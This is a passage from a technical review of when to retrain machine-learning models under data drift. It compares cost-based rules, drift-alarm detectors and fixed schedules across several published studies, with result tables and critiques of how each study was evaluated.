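The user must state the retraining cost in the same units as the errors, for example by deciding that five seconds of training count as much as 150 wrong answers. The table averages results over a range of such costs. The excess is the percentage by which a rule's total cost exceeded that of the best possible schedule, which Mahadevan and Mathioudakis computed in hindsight.

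| Rule | Electricity prices: excess, retrainings, accuracy | Flight delays: excess, retrainings, accuracy | Forest types: excess, retrainings, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA | 8%, 2.4, 68% | 6%, 27.7, 60% | 26%, 16.6, 66% |
| ADWIN alarms | 286%, 20.0, 72% | 86%, 24.0, 62% | 74%, 43.2, 80% |
| DDM alarms | 157%, 11.6, 73% | 100%, 10.6, 60% | 57%, 26.0, 76% |
| Never retrain | 17%, 0, 64% | 141%, 0, 54% | 189%, 0, 53% |

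CARA had a much lower total cost than retraining on alarms from the two error-based detectors. On the electricity data, even never retraining had a much lower total cost than either detector. However, the total includes CARA's own measure of staleness, which favors CARA over rules that were not designed to minimize that measure. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report that CARA is more accurate than the detectors on real data. This holds when the retraining cost is low, but on these averages ADWIN was more accurate than CARA on all three datasets.

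Another version of CARA ignores the current data and retrains at a fixed interval chosen using past data. Its excess was 5% on flight delays, slightly lower than that of the version with a staleness threshold, and 64% on the electricity data.

### Forecasting the gain

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes the task always stays equally difficult. Their own method, UPF, forecasts the errors of the current model and of models that the team has not trained yet. It minimizes

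α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in all periods

where α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. In the dollar example, with a million predictions per period, α = 2,000 / 100,000 = 0.02.

Before using any forecast, a team can check whether retraining could be worthwhile. Suppose training on one more period of data changes the error in any period by at most L. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule over T periods then has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With α = 0.02, L = 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) and five periods, the limit is 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the best schedule has no retrainings. L is hard to know in advance, though past models can suggest a value.

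If retraining might pay, UPF proceeds in four steps:

1. It collects the error rates of past models on the periods after their training. In the main experiments, the team has already trained a model in each of several earlier periods.
2. It fits a simple linear regression that predicts an error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and some summary statistics of the drift.
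3. It turns each prediction into a probability distribution, which gives a range of possible total costs for retraining now and for keeping the model. Both ranges assume that UPF will make the later decisions too.
4. It compares the 95th percentiles of the two ranges and picks the option with the lower one. It refits the regression as new results arrive.

Because UPF uses the 95th percentile, it keeps the old model when retraining looks slightly cheaper on average but might turn out very badly. UPF uses a drift score as one input to its forecast of the gain from retraining, with no fixed alarm threshold. If drift has not predicted errors in the past, the regression can give it little weight.

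The table shows results on the electricity data when retraining is cheap and when it is expensive. The last row shows results for the best possible schedule in hindsight.

| Rule | α = 0.1: retrainings, accuracy, total cost | α = 0.9: retrainings, accuracy, total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarms | 1.0, 70%, 2.47 | 1.0, 70%, 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3, 66%, 2.73 | 0, 65%, 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5, 75%, 2.24 | 0.1, 68%, 2.69 |
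| Best possible | 5.6, 83%, 1.93 | 0, 66%, 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained once regardless of the cost of retraining, which was too many times when the cost was high and far too few when it was low. A stricter or looser alarm threshold would change the number of retrainings, but the right threshold depends on α, and a significance level is not defined in terms of cost.

Across the full range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on flight delays. Some margins were tiny. On a set of fake and genuine reviews, the summary scores were 0.1293 for UPF, 0.1294 for CARA and 0.1298 for ADWIN. The largest improvement was on wildlife photos, where each retraining could also change the network design, so some of the gain may have come from better designs, which drift scores do not measure.

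UPF needs several past models and labelled data to compare them on. A team that has retrained every week and kept its old models already has these, but a team that has retrained only once doesn't have enough past models. Both UPF and CARA depend on labels, so they react slowly when labels arrive late.

### Updating within a budget

Some teams have a fixed budget for updates instead of a price for each one. A phone, for example, may have enough energy to update its model in only one time step out of ten. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for this case. Each update is a few training steps on recent data, much less than a full retraining.

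The rule keeps a running debt Q, which starts at zero. If an update costs λ and the budget per time step is b, then after each step

Q becomes max(0, Q + λ − b) after an update, and max(0, Q − b) otherwise.

The model updates if V · G > λQ + ½(λ² − 2bλ), where G is the estimated gain, Q is the debt from earlier updates, and V weights accuracy against the budget. With λ = 1 and b = 0.1, the threshold on the right is 0.4 when there is no debt. An update raises the debt to 0.9 and the threshold to 1.3, so a second update immediately afterward needs a much larger estimated gain. Without further updates, the debt shrinks by 0.1 per step and is gone after nine steps.

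The true gain depends on future data, so Piaseczny and colleagues replace it with an estimate based on past losses:

G = k₁ · (current loss − lowest loss so far) + k₂ · (current loss − previous loss)

The rule measures how far the loss has degraded from its old minimum. If the cases have permanently become harder, the loss stays above that minimum, and the rule may keep using its update budget on updates that achieve nothing. The proof that the average update rate approaches the budget over time also assumes a perfect estimate of the gain, though in the experiments the rate did settle near its target.

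Those experiments used images whose style or source changed over 250 time steps, with updates allowed at 10% of the steps. On PACS, a set of pictures in several styles, RCCDA's average accuracy was 72.8% when the style changed in sudden bursts, compared with 65.1% for updates at regular intervals. When new styles appeared at random times, RCCDA averaged 73.0% and regular updates 55.3%. Timing mattered less when the changes were gradual. On images of digits that changed gradually, RCCDA beat regular updates by only 1.5 to 1.9 points, well within the variation between runs. A drop in accuracy seems to predict the gain from retraining well when a sudden change brings in material that the model can learn, which is how these experiments created drift.

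### Repair, rollback and asking a person

The right response to an alarm can also be something other than retraining. For example, if an input field has gone empty, the old model may work as well as before once engineers repair the field. A rollback undoes a bad retraining by restoring the previous model. It does not help when drift has made an unchanged model worse, since older versions were usually trained on even less of the new data.

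*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* combines these responses in a framework called RAR. It retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and accuracy has fallen by at least five points. If there is an alarm but too few labels or too small a drop in accuracy, RAR alerts a person and keeps the current model. A separate check looks for corrupted inputs, such as a column that freezes at one value or whose mean moves by more than three standard deviations. If this check finds sustained corruption during a new model's trial, RAR restores the old model and blocks retraining until the data are clean again or a time limit passes.

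The trial is a direct way to measure the retraining gain. In its final stage, the new model serves all traffic for 600 labelled examples while the old one makes predictions in the background. Only the examples on which exactly one of them is right can separate the two. Suppose the new model alone is right on 40 and the old one alone on 28. The estimated gain is 12/600, or two points, and RAR's test statistic is

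z = (40 − 28) / √(40 + 28) ≈ 1.46

RAR releases the new model if z is at least 1, which is weak evidence. The estimated gain of two points has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a team would need about 4,400 labelled examples to measure such a gain to within one point with 95% confidence. A team can use a short trial to catch a very bad model, but not to determine whether a gain is above or below a break-even gain of two points.

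RAR's results on 13 data streams were mixed. When a retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, the best or joint best policy on every stream was either to retrain every 2,700 examples or to retrain at every ADWIN alarm and release the model at once. RAR beat all three alternatives (these two policies and never retraining) on only four streams, and only within a certain range of retraining costs. On the forest data, for example, that range was about 146 to 1,706 errors per retraining. RAR made roughly 9,600 predictions per retraining there, so the range corresponds to break-even gains of about 1.5 to 18 points. The two-point break-even gain in the dollar example would fall just inside it.

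RAR avoided some unnecessary retraining. On a stream of poker hands with almost no drift, it never retrained, while the fixed schedule retrained 379 times without benefit. On a stream with one inserted abrupt change, RAR retrained 60 times before the change over 30 runs, while the policy of retraining on ADWIN alarms did so 510 times. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, since the underlying electricity data also drift. However, RAR made fewer correct predictions than the ADWIN policy on that stream.

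The trials often did more harm than good, because they delayed good models and rejected many that would have helped. When one retraining was counted as equal to one error, removing the trials from RAR improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams, even though this also removed every rollback. This finding applies when retraining carries a small penalty and all errors are equally serious. A bank that could lose a great deal from one faulty release might still want the trials.

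There was no clear evidence that rollback helped on corrupted data either. On flight data with a subtle fault that the input check was designed to miss, RAR made about 25,800 fewer correct predictions than the ADWIN policy, after costs. But it was about 28,700 behind on the same data without the fault, so most of the shortfall probably has little to do with corruption or rollback. The check caught 99.9% of the examples corrupted by obvious faults.

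The experiments provide the least evidence about asking a person to investigate. An alert in the simulation costs 5% as much as a retraining, but nobody receives it, so no one repairs a field, labels a sample or blocks a fraudster. A policy that only sends alerts therefore results in the same predictions as one that does nothing, and always scores slightly worse because of the cost of the alerts. At a real company, the value of an alert would depend on what the person who receives it can find out and fix.

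## Drift-triggered retraining on tabular and log data

The most direct test of retraining on drift is to run copies of one model on the same data stream, retrain one copy at every drift alarm and another on a schedule, and compare the results. Several studies have done this with tabular data, computer logs and network records. Some of their detectors monitor the inputs, while others monitor the model's errors and therefore need labels.

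In *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection*, Werner, Kumar and colleagues (2023) ran a small comparison of retraining schedules. They trained a random forest on the first 5,000 examples of Forest Covertype, a dataset that records 54 features of small plots of land and the type of forest on each, then ran four versions of the model on the rest. One version was never retrained, one was retrained every 5,000 examples, and the other two were each retrained when a drift detector raised an alarm. One detector was an incremental KS test on the inputs, and the other was STUDD, which tracks how well a second model imitates the deployed one.

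The version with the KS test was slightly more accurate than the scheduled one and used half as many labels. STUDD used labels for only 3% of the stream. Its accuracy was between that of never retraining and that of retraining on a schedule, and it took by far the longest to run.

The slight difference in accuracy means little because it comes from a single dataset, which Werner and colleagues used to motivate a study of detectors' computing needs. The saving in labels is larger but hard to interpret. Forest Covertype has 581,012 examples, so the schedule would have retrained about 115 times. Retraining every 10,000 examples would also have used half the labels, and it might have been just as accurate. To test whether the alarms came at good moments, a study needs to compare them with a *matched schedule*, which retrains about as many times as the alarms did.

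### Alarms and schedules with the same budget

Dasari comes closer to this by giving every policy the same maximum number of retrainings. The study's 3,933 simulated runs compare four policies:

- retraining at regular intervals
- retraining when the error over the last 200 examples exceeds a threshold
- retraining when ADWIN detects a change in the error rate
- never retraining

Both alarm policies monitor errors, so the study does not test drift scores computed on inputs. The setup should favour alarms, because errors reflect model performance more directly than inputs do, and every label arrived immediately after the prediction.

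Most runs used artificial streams of 10,000 examples with ten random inputs. Halfway through, the rule that determines the labels changed all at once, gradually over 1,000 examples, or back and forth every 1,000 examples. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. In the main runs, a new model went live only after a delay of 11 to 520 examples, and no other retraining could start in the meantime. The model was a linear classifier. In one set of runs it stayed frozen between retrainings, and in another it also learned from every labelled example as it arrived.

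The table shows the average accuracy of the frozen models after the drift began.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining beat retraining on ADWIN alarms by 9 points under abrupt drift and 16 under gradual drift, and both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under recurring drift, ADWIN and the error threshold both did better than the schedule, but the error threshold's 4.1-point lead was not significant.

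Dasari repeated the comparison on two other tasks, classifying network traffic as harmless or malicious and predicting loan defaults. The schedule again had the highest average accuracy among frozen models. On the network data it reached 84.4%, compared with 75.8% for the error threshold and 71.2% for ADWIN. On the loan data it led ADWIN by only 1.2 percentage points. These differences are less certain because Dasari inserted drift into real records from different periods and used only three versions of each stream.

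The choice of policy hardly mattered for the models that learned from every example. On the artificial data, all four policies reached between 77.1% and 77.4% accuracy. Across the three datasets, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a practically important difference, which Dasari defined in advance as more than two points of accuracy and at least a medium effect size. A continuously updated model that never retrained was more accurate than the best frozen one on every dataset, by about 12 points on both the artificial and network data and by one point on the loan data.

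A team that can update its model continuously may therefore not need a retraining trigger. But this result depends on immediate labels, which a fraud team does not have. It also depends on a simple model, where many small updates lead to much the same solution as a full retraining. Dasari notes that large neural networks may behave differently.

### Why the schedule did better

The schedule had an advantage in these streams because the drift always came halfway through, when about half of the retraining budget was left. With a budget of five, retraining happened every 2,000 examples, and the first retraining after the drift came 1,000 examples after it. With a budget of 20, that delay was 500 examples. The other half of the budget was used before the drift, when retraining could achieve little.

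The error threshold often had nothing left. With the shortest delay, it spent its whole budget before the drift, 11.7 retrainings on average. The threshold was an error of 27%, and the normal error was about 23.8%. In a window of 200 examples, chance alone makes the measured error vary with a standard deviation of

√(0.238 × 0.762 / 200) ≈ 0.030

or three percentage points. The threshold was only about one standard deviation above the normal error, so even a perfectly steady stream would cross it regularly.

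The error-threshold policy performed much better when releases were slower. With a delay of 520 examples, it retrained only 4.2 times on average after the drift, because no retraining could start while another was in progress. Its accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49.3% with the shortest delay to 71.7%, slightly above the schedule's average of 70.3%. A minimum wait between retrainings would presumably have the same effect without slowing releases. The policy's poor average is therefore due more to how Dasari set the trigger than to reacting to errors in general.

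ADWIN had the opposite problem. Under gradual drift it used only 30% of its budget, so part of the 16-point gap comes from too few retrainings, not from badly timed ones. Dasari set its window to 500 examples. If that is the most the window could hold, ADWIN's original formula requires the error rates in two halves of 250 examples to differ by about

√( ln(4 × 500 / 0.002) / (2 × 125) ) ≈ 0.24

or 24 points. When the error rises from about 25% to 50% over 1,000 examples, the halves differ by only about six points. Even an abrupt rise of 25 points barely exceeds the limit. This would explain why ADWIN detected the abrupt drift with some random seeds and missed it completely with others. ADWIN becomes much more sensitive with a longer window, so these results may not hold for other settings.

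The delay also disrupted the schedule in one case, when the budget was 20. The schedule called for retraining every 500 examples, but the longest delay in the main runs was 520. At that delay, every second retraining could not start, so the schedule used only half of its budget. A team can avoid this by keeping the interval longer than the time it takes to train and release a model.

Late labels would slow both alarm policies, and Dasari expects their performance to drop more than the schedule's. Scheduled retraining would still happen on time, but with older data.

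### Drift that did no consistent harm

Dasari considered five real datasets and kept only those in which a model could learn the task, the data shifted over time, and the shift lowered the model's performance. Three datasets did not meet these criteria. In records of pump sensors, the model was right more than 99.97% of the time both before and after Dasari inserted drift. A wind farm's records did not contain enough separate periods to compare.

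The third was the fraud dataset of 590,000 card payments in which 190 of 428 columns shifted with no consistent loss of accuracy. Dasari compared its earlier and later halves and counted a column as shifted if the KS test gave a p-value below 0.001. With 295,000 payments in each half, a gap of about half a percentage point between the cumulative distributions would meet that threshold, so some of these shifts may have been tiny. A team that retrained whenever many columns had shifted would have retrained here without a clear need.

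Monitoring the error rate did not solve the problem. In 51 of 54 trial settings on the fraud data, ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms before the midpoint. Dasari attributes the false alarms to the rarity of fraud, which made the error rate very unstable.

Excluding such datasets from a comparison of retraining policies makes sense, because the policies could hardly differ on them, but it means the main results come only from streams in which drift did harm. On the artificial streams with abrupt or gradual drift, retraining on the schedule gained about 21 points over never retraining, far more than a team with data like these payments could expect.

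### Disk and job failures

Detectors that monitor inputs had mixed results on logs from data centres. In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict which hard drives would fail at the storage company Backblaze and which computing jobs would fail at Alibaba and Google. They compared retraining on a fixed schedule (monthly for Backblaze, weekly for Alibaba and daily for Google) with retraining only when a KS test found that new inputs differed from the training data. They tried three versions of the test, using all columns, a PCA summary of the columns, or only the columns with above-average importance to the model.

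No version worked well on all three datasets:

- On the Alibaba data, the test on all columns never raised an alarm. The model stayed as it was, and its AUROC was at least four points lower than with the other methods. The test on important columns gave the highest AUROC and used 44% less energy than weekly retraining.
- On the Google data, the test on important columns and the PCA version raised alarms so often that they used more energy than daily retraining. The test on all columns kept the AUROC and saved about 8%.
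- On the Backblaze data, all three versions matched the AUROC of monthly retraining. The test on important columns used the least energy, about 6% less than the schedule.

The savings come from the best detector for each dataset, which Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues could identify only after comparing all the results. On the Google data, retraining with the best detector for Alibaba would have used more energy than retraining on a schedule, while the best detector for Google would have left the Alibaba model out of date. The test on all columns may have missed the drift in the Alibaba data because stable columns hid changes in the important ones, but the study does not establish the cause.

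Retraining on only the most recent data, instead of on everything collected so far, reduced the energy used by scheduled retraining by up to 25%. That is more than the best detector saved on two of the three datasets, and it requires no detector. The amounts of energy were small. The largest saving, at Alibaba, would be about 1,000 kilojoules a year, enough to boil about three litres of water. Such savings would matter for a company with thousands of these models or with much larger ones. For a single small model, the engineers' time to find the cause of each failure and label it probably costs far more than the energy saved.

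### Capacity forecasts at a bank

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025), a second study led by the same researcher, tested drift alarms at the bank ING. It used 16 series of measurements that tracked the processor and memory use of eight machines over about nine months. A separate model forecasts the next two weeks of each series so that engineers can provide enough capacity. ING retrained these models every month. Retraining more often would have taken too much computing time once the bank extended the system to many more machines.

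They compared monthly retraining with a detector called FEDD, which needs no forecasts or errors. FEDD computes eight statistics of the series, such as its variance and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, and compares those from the last two weeks with those from an eight-week reference window. If FEDD had found drift by the end of a week, the model was due for retraining on all the data so far.

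FEDD reduced the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Compared with monthly retraining, the forecast error was lower for seven series, equal for one and higher for eight. The average error across all 16 series was about 0.8% higher. Most of the increase came from one machine, whose error was 5.7% higher for processor use and 19.2% higher for memory. Without that machine, the average error was about 0.9% lower than with monthly retraining.

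The exceptional machine had short, sudden changes. After an alarm, FEDD pauses until it has collected enough data for a new reference window, and it missed a large change during one of these pauses. The retraining after its first alarm also came too early, when the training data contained little of the new pattern.

For the other machines, halving the number of retrainings made little difference. The FEDD alarms may have come at the right times, or the timing may have mattered little. Models that never retrained kept a fairly constant error on most of the processor series, although the error on several memory series rose gradually. Retraining every two months would have avoided about as many retrainings as FEDD did, but Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues did not test that schedule.

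### Malware and network traffic

Malware changes quickly because its developers try to avoid detection. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, used Android malware from five families, dated 2005 to 2020. They sorted each family by date into batches of 50 samples. For each of the 20 ordered pairs of families, a classifier had to distinguish successive batches of one family from a fixed sample of the other.

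They compared a model trained once, a model retrained on every batch, and models retrained only when a detector found a change in the inputs. One detector was MMD. Another grouped the samples into clusters and tracked how well separated the clusters were. The third used a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where most samples lie, and tracked the share of samples outside it. The table shows the average results for a small neural network, with typical settings for each detector.

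| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| Every batch | 96.7% | none |
| One-class support vector machine | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Clusters | 94.8% | about 58% |
| MMD | 93.8% | about 69% |

The one-class detector kept 87% of the gain from constant retraining with about a third as many retrainings. This is the strongest result for input-based alarms among these studies, but the set-up makes it look better than it would in practice. Berruz Chungata and colleagues chose the detectors' settings from those with the best trade-offs on the test data, which a team can't know in advance. They also tuned the classifiers on the test samples because they had too few for a separate validation set, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Labels were available immediately, and every retraining used only 30 samples from the changing family.

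The study's schedule also retrained on every batch, which is as often as possible. Retraining on every third batch would have avoided 67% of the retrainings, about as many as the detectors did. The study didn't test that schedule, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from the detectors' timing.

The evidence on network traffic has a similar gap. In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) used a year of encrypted traffic from a Czech internet provider. Their classifier identified more than 100 services from features such as the sizes and directions of the first packets in a connection. They computed a drift score for each feature with a rescaled Wasserstein distance, then averaged the scores, weighting each feature by how much the classifier relied on it.

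Without retraining, the average F1 over the year was 0.546. Retraining at each alarm raised it to 0.857 with 33 retrainings, or about one every 11 days. Using an unweighted average of the drift scores gave nearly the same F1, 0.856, with 28 retrainings. Soukup and colleagues argue that regular retraining would be mostly unnecessary, but they did not test a retraining schedule.

In their data, the drift score tracked F1 only some of the time. In March, a change in the monitoring equipment affected most services, the drift score jumped, and F1 fell sharply. The alarms triggered several retrainings in a row, after which the model recovered. But the score also rose every weekend, sometimes almost to the alarm threshold, with no significant effect on performance. From May to July, F1 declined between alarms while the score changed little.

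When the 28 services that drifted most often were removed, the number of alarms rose from 33 to 53, and the average F1 rose to 0.91. The remaining services may have been easier to recognize, but the 20 extra retrainings may also explain part of the improvement.

Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill (2022), in *Autoregressive Based Drift Detection Method*, also retrained on alarms without comparing the results with scheduled retraining. They tested eight error-monitoring detectors, including their own, ADDM, on five real datasets. On Beijing air-quality data, ADWIN triggered 195 retrainings, with an average loss of 0.016, while ADDM triggered five, with a loss of 0.006. On electricity prices, ADWIN's 12 retrainings gave a lower loss than ADDM's five (0.234 against 0.290). More alarms therefore did not reliably mean a higher or lower loss. The losses are also hard to compare because the researchers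 averaged each detector's loss over the periods that followed its own alarms, which means the detectors were scored on different data.

### A learned policy for flight delays

*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* compares updating a model on a schedule or when drift crosses a threshold with a policy that learns when to update. The policy is a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that learns from past results which action works best in which situation. After each batch of 200 flights, it selects whether to update a linear classifier that predicts delays of more than 15 minutes. The policy's reward rises with F1 and falls with the time spent on updates.

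| Policy | Updates | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 batches | about 58 | 0.172 | 0.509 |
| High drift score in three batches in a row | about 67 | 0.155 | 0.500 |
| Learned policy | about 9 | 0.207 | 0.506 |

The learned policy had a higher F1 with far fewer updates, and the study reports that it also beat a matched schedule that updated every 64 batches. The policy's results changed little when labels arrived up to ten batches late. The drift threshold did slightly worse than the schedule despite updating more often, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

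However, none of the models predicted delays usefully. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on delayed flights and on punctual ones, and guessing gives 0.5. About 17.5% of the flights were delayed, so a rule that called every flight delayed would have an F1 of about

2 × 0.175 / (1 + 0.175) ≈ 0.30

which is higher than any policy achieved. For a model that is no better than guessing, F1 rises when the model predicts more delays. The learned policy's models caught 60% of the delayed flights, compared with 48% for the schedule every ten batches, and this probably accounts for much of their lead. The comparison therefore says little about when to update a model that works.

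The study's reward experiment is more useful because it shows that how well a learned retraining trigger works depends on the metric used to reward it. Basing the policy's reward on accuracy instead of F1 increased the number of updates from eight to 169 and lowered F1 from 0.229 to 0.181.

### A preregistered comparison

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, fixed their criterion for success before running their experiment. Researchers who invent a trigger can otherwise choose the comparison in which it looks best. The study used short written requests rather than tables, but its detectors monitored errors, so the type of input matters less.

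The model chose one of five options for each request. It decided automatically when its confidence was above a threshold and passed the other requests to a person. A wrong automatic decision cost 10 units and each human review cost 1. People also reviewed a random 5% of the automatic decisions, and the detectors received only these audited results.

Each stream had 9,000 requests, and a change began between request 3,000 and request 5,000. In one kind of stream, requests on new topics arrived. In another, the language changed from Portuguese to English, which hardly affected the model's accuracy on the requests it handled alone. In a third, two pairs of labels swapped meanings, which is pure concept drift. Brom and Weigang's method, a Bayesian loop, retrained when the audits made it very probable that the accuracy of automatic decisions had fallen below 95%. The table gives the average cost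 per request.

| Policy | New topics | New language | Swapped labels | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian loop | 0.764 | 0.402 | 0.825 | 0.433 |
| Retrain every 3,000 requests | 0.720 | 0.466 | 0.806 | 0.482 |
| DDM | 0.843 | 0.448 | 0.838 | 0.500 |
| ADWIN | 0.795 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 0.475 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.815 | 0.428 | 0.843 | 0.476 |
| Reset the confidence threshold, never retrain | 0.668 | 0.413 | 0.773 | 0.442 |
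| Never retrain or reset | 0.920 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 0.475 |

To succeed, the loop had to be cheaper than the schedule, the best competitor from the tuning runs, for at least two of the three changes. It was cheaper only for the change of language, so it failed. The loop saved money when there was nothing to repair, because it rarely retrained, but it reacted too little when the model got worse.

The schedule also cost less than DDM, ADWIN and Page-Hinkley for both harmful changes. The detectors had few labels to use, since the audits produced only about 25 for every 500 requests. After the labels swapped, ADWIN never triggered retraining, so it cost the same as doing nothing.

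The costs in the table do not include retraining. If each retraining costs as much as 50 reviews, the schedule's three retrainings add about 0.017 per request. The schedule and the loop then show no detectable difference in cost for the harmful changes, but the schedule still costs less on average than each of the three standard detectors.

For both harmful changes, the cheapest policy never retrained the model. After every 500 requests, it used recent labels to set a new confidence threshold, so that the model passed more requests to people when it became less reliable. It needed 302 labels per 1,000 requests for new topics and 572 for swapped labels, while the loop needed 110 and 133. Brom and Weigang had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their finding that the loop failed. The policy is a reasonable option for a team with enough reviewers.

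### When alarms do better than schedules

The table compares the main results. "Fewer" and "less" are relative to the schedule.

| Study and data | Detector watched | Schedule | Retraining on alarms | Result of using alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werner and colleagues, forest types, KS test | inputs | every 5,000 examples | half the labels | slightly higher accuracy |
| Dasari, artificial data, ADWIN | errors | same maximum budget | fewer under gradual drift | accuracy 9 points lower (abrupt), 16 lower (gradual), 2 higher (recurring) |
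| Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, Alibaba jobs, important columns | inputs | weekly | 44% less energy | highest AUROC |
| Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, Alibaba jobs, all columns | inputs | weekly | none | AUROC at least 4 points lower |
| Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, capacity at ING | inputs | monthly | 50% to 67% fewer | error lower in 7 series, equal in 1, higher in 8 |
| Berruz Chungata and colleagues, malware | inputs | every batch of 50 | 58% to 69% fewer | accuracy 2 to 3 points lower |
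| Soukup and colleagues, network traffic | inputs | none | 33 in a year | F1 of 0.857, against 0.546 without retraining |
| Brom and Weigang, requests, ADWIN | audited errors | every 3,000 requests | 0.9 (new topics) and 0 (swapped labels), against 3 | about 10% higher cost for both harmful changes |

The favourable results mostly come from comparisons with frequent retraining schedules. When a schedule already retrains on every batch, a drift alarm can only reduce the number of retrainings. The malware and capacity studies show that a team can often skip half or more of them with little loss in performance, but not that it needs a drift detector to choose which ones to skip.

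Alarms could in principle help more when scheduled retraining is infrequent. If a sudden, lasting change comes at a random time, a schedule that retrains every T examples will next retrain T/2 examples after the change on average. An alarm helps only if it comes sooner, and the alarms in these studies were often slow. In Brom and Weigang's streams, the first scheduled retraining came about 2,000 requests after the change on average. The Bayesian loop's median first retraining came after 1,924 requests for new topics and 2,792 for swapped labels, so it was barely faster than the schedule for new topics and slower for swapped labels.

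A very fast alarm has a different problem, because there are few examples of the new situation to train on. This happened on the exceptional machine at ING, and the traffic classifier needed several retrainings after the change in March. On a schedule, the next retraining corrects a premature one. With an alarm, the model may remain only partly adapted, because no further alarm may follow if the data then stay stable. Waiting for enough new examples, or planning a second retraining some time after each alarm, would reduce this problem.

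When changes recurred, retraining after alarms did slightly better than retraining on a schedule in Dasari's streams, but worse on the ING machine whose changes were short. The difference is probably due to whether each state lasted long enough for the detector to respond. Dasari's streams stayed in one state for 1,000 examples, and the error threshold used a window of only 200. On the ING machine, FEDD needed weeks of data for a new reference window, which was too slow for changes that soon disappeared.

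Combining scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining might work better than either alone. Dasari suggests a basic schedule with extra retraining after alarms. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest scheduled retraining for series with short, sudden changes and alarm-triggered retraining for the rest. Neither study tested its suggestion.

A team with a year of stored, labelled data can run the missing comparison itself. It replays the year with its detector, releasing each label only at the point when it originally arrived, and counts the retrainings. If there are 12, it replays the year with 12 evenly spaced retrainings, and repeats this, shifting the schedule by a few days each time. If the model retrained after alarms is no more accurate than the models retrained on most of these schedules, the detector's timing did not improve accuracy that year, and monthly retraining would have worked as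 well.

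## Drift-triggered retraining on images and text

Böther, Robroek and colleagues (2025), in *Modyn*, made the most direct comparison of drift alarms with retraining schedules outside tabular data. Modyn is an open-source platform that keeps training a model as new data arrive. It can replay an old data stream under different triggers, so that all of them are tested on the same data. They replayed 84 years of school yearbook photos and 34 years of scientific paper titles. Both streams drift naturally as hairstyles and research topics change, without added noise or swapped labels.

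### How Modyn detects drift

Modyn's drift triggers work on embeddings:

1. The most recently trained model turns each new photo or title into an embedding.
2. At regular intervals, such as every 250 examples, Modyn computes the MMD between the current window and the reference window. The reference window holds the data that were current at the last training.
3. If the score is high enough, Modyn trains the model again, and the current window becomes the new reference.

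Slow drift can therefore add up between trainings until it raises an alarm.

One way to decide whether a score is high enough to raise an alarm is to use a fixed threshold. The other, *AutoDrift*, raises an alarm when the new score would be in the top 5% of the last 15 scores. With only 15 scores, the new one has to be about as high as the highest of them.

AutoDrift doesn't require the user to choose a threshold, but it triggers retraining even when there is no drift. If the scores only fluctuate around a steady level, each new score has roughly a 1 in 16 chance of being the highest of the latest 16, so AutoDrift starts a training about once every 16 checks.

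AutoDrift does have an advantage over a fixed threshold after each retraining, when the new embeddings put the scores on a different scale, because it adapts as new scores replace the old ones.

In these experiments, Modyn started each retraining from the previous model and used only the data that had arrived since. Every label was available immediately, so the experiments do not test drift triggers where they should be most useful, when labels take weeks or months to arrive.

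### Scoring a sequence of models

A trigger that starts 14 trainings produces 14 models, and the accuracy of any one model is a poor measure of the whole sequence. Böther and colleagues therefore test the latest model whose training data ended before each period, as would happen in real use, and average the results over all periods. For example, if one training uses data up to 1954 and the next uses data up to 1968, the first model classifies the photos from 1960.

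Böther and colleagues also define a second score, which tests the next model in the sequence on each period, so the 1968 model would classify the photos from 1960. This score would favour triggers that rarely fire. If a trigger fired only once, at the very end, its final model would be scored on every period after training on photos from all of them. They therefore used the first score to compare triggers.

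The first score still omits the delay for testing before a new model goes into service. It also gives every period equal weight, however many examples the period contains. This matters little for the yearbook photos, which are spread evenly over the years, but it matters more for the papers, because the number of new papers grew steeply. A team that wants to reduce its total number of wrong predictions would want the recent, busier years to count for more.

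### Yearbook photos

The yearbook data contain 33,431 training photos from 1930 to 2013. A small convolutional network classifies the student in each photo as male or female. Accuracy dropped on photos from the 1970s for models trained only on earlier ones.

The table shows the average accuracy over three runs. Böther and colleagues started counting trainings only once every trigger had fired. They give no count for the five-year schedule, but the yearly schedule's 75 trainings imply about 15. The last column adds up each trigger's wrong answers and trainings for a million photos, counting each training as 1,000 wrong answers.

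| Trigger | Trainings | Accuracy | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 75 | 93.1% | 144,000 |
| Every three years | 26 | 92.8% | 98,000 |
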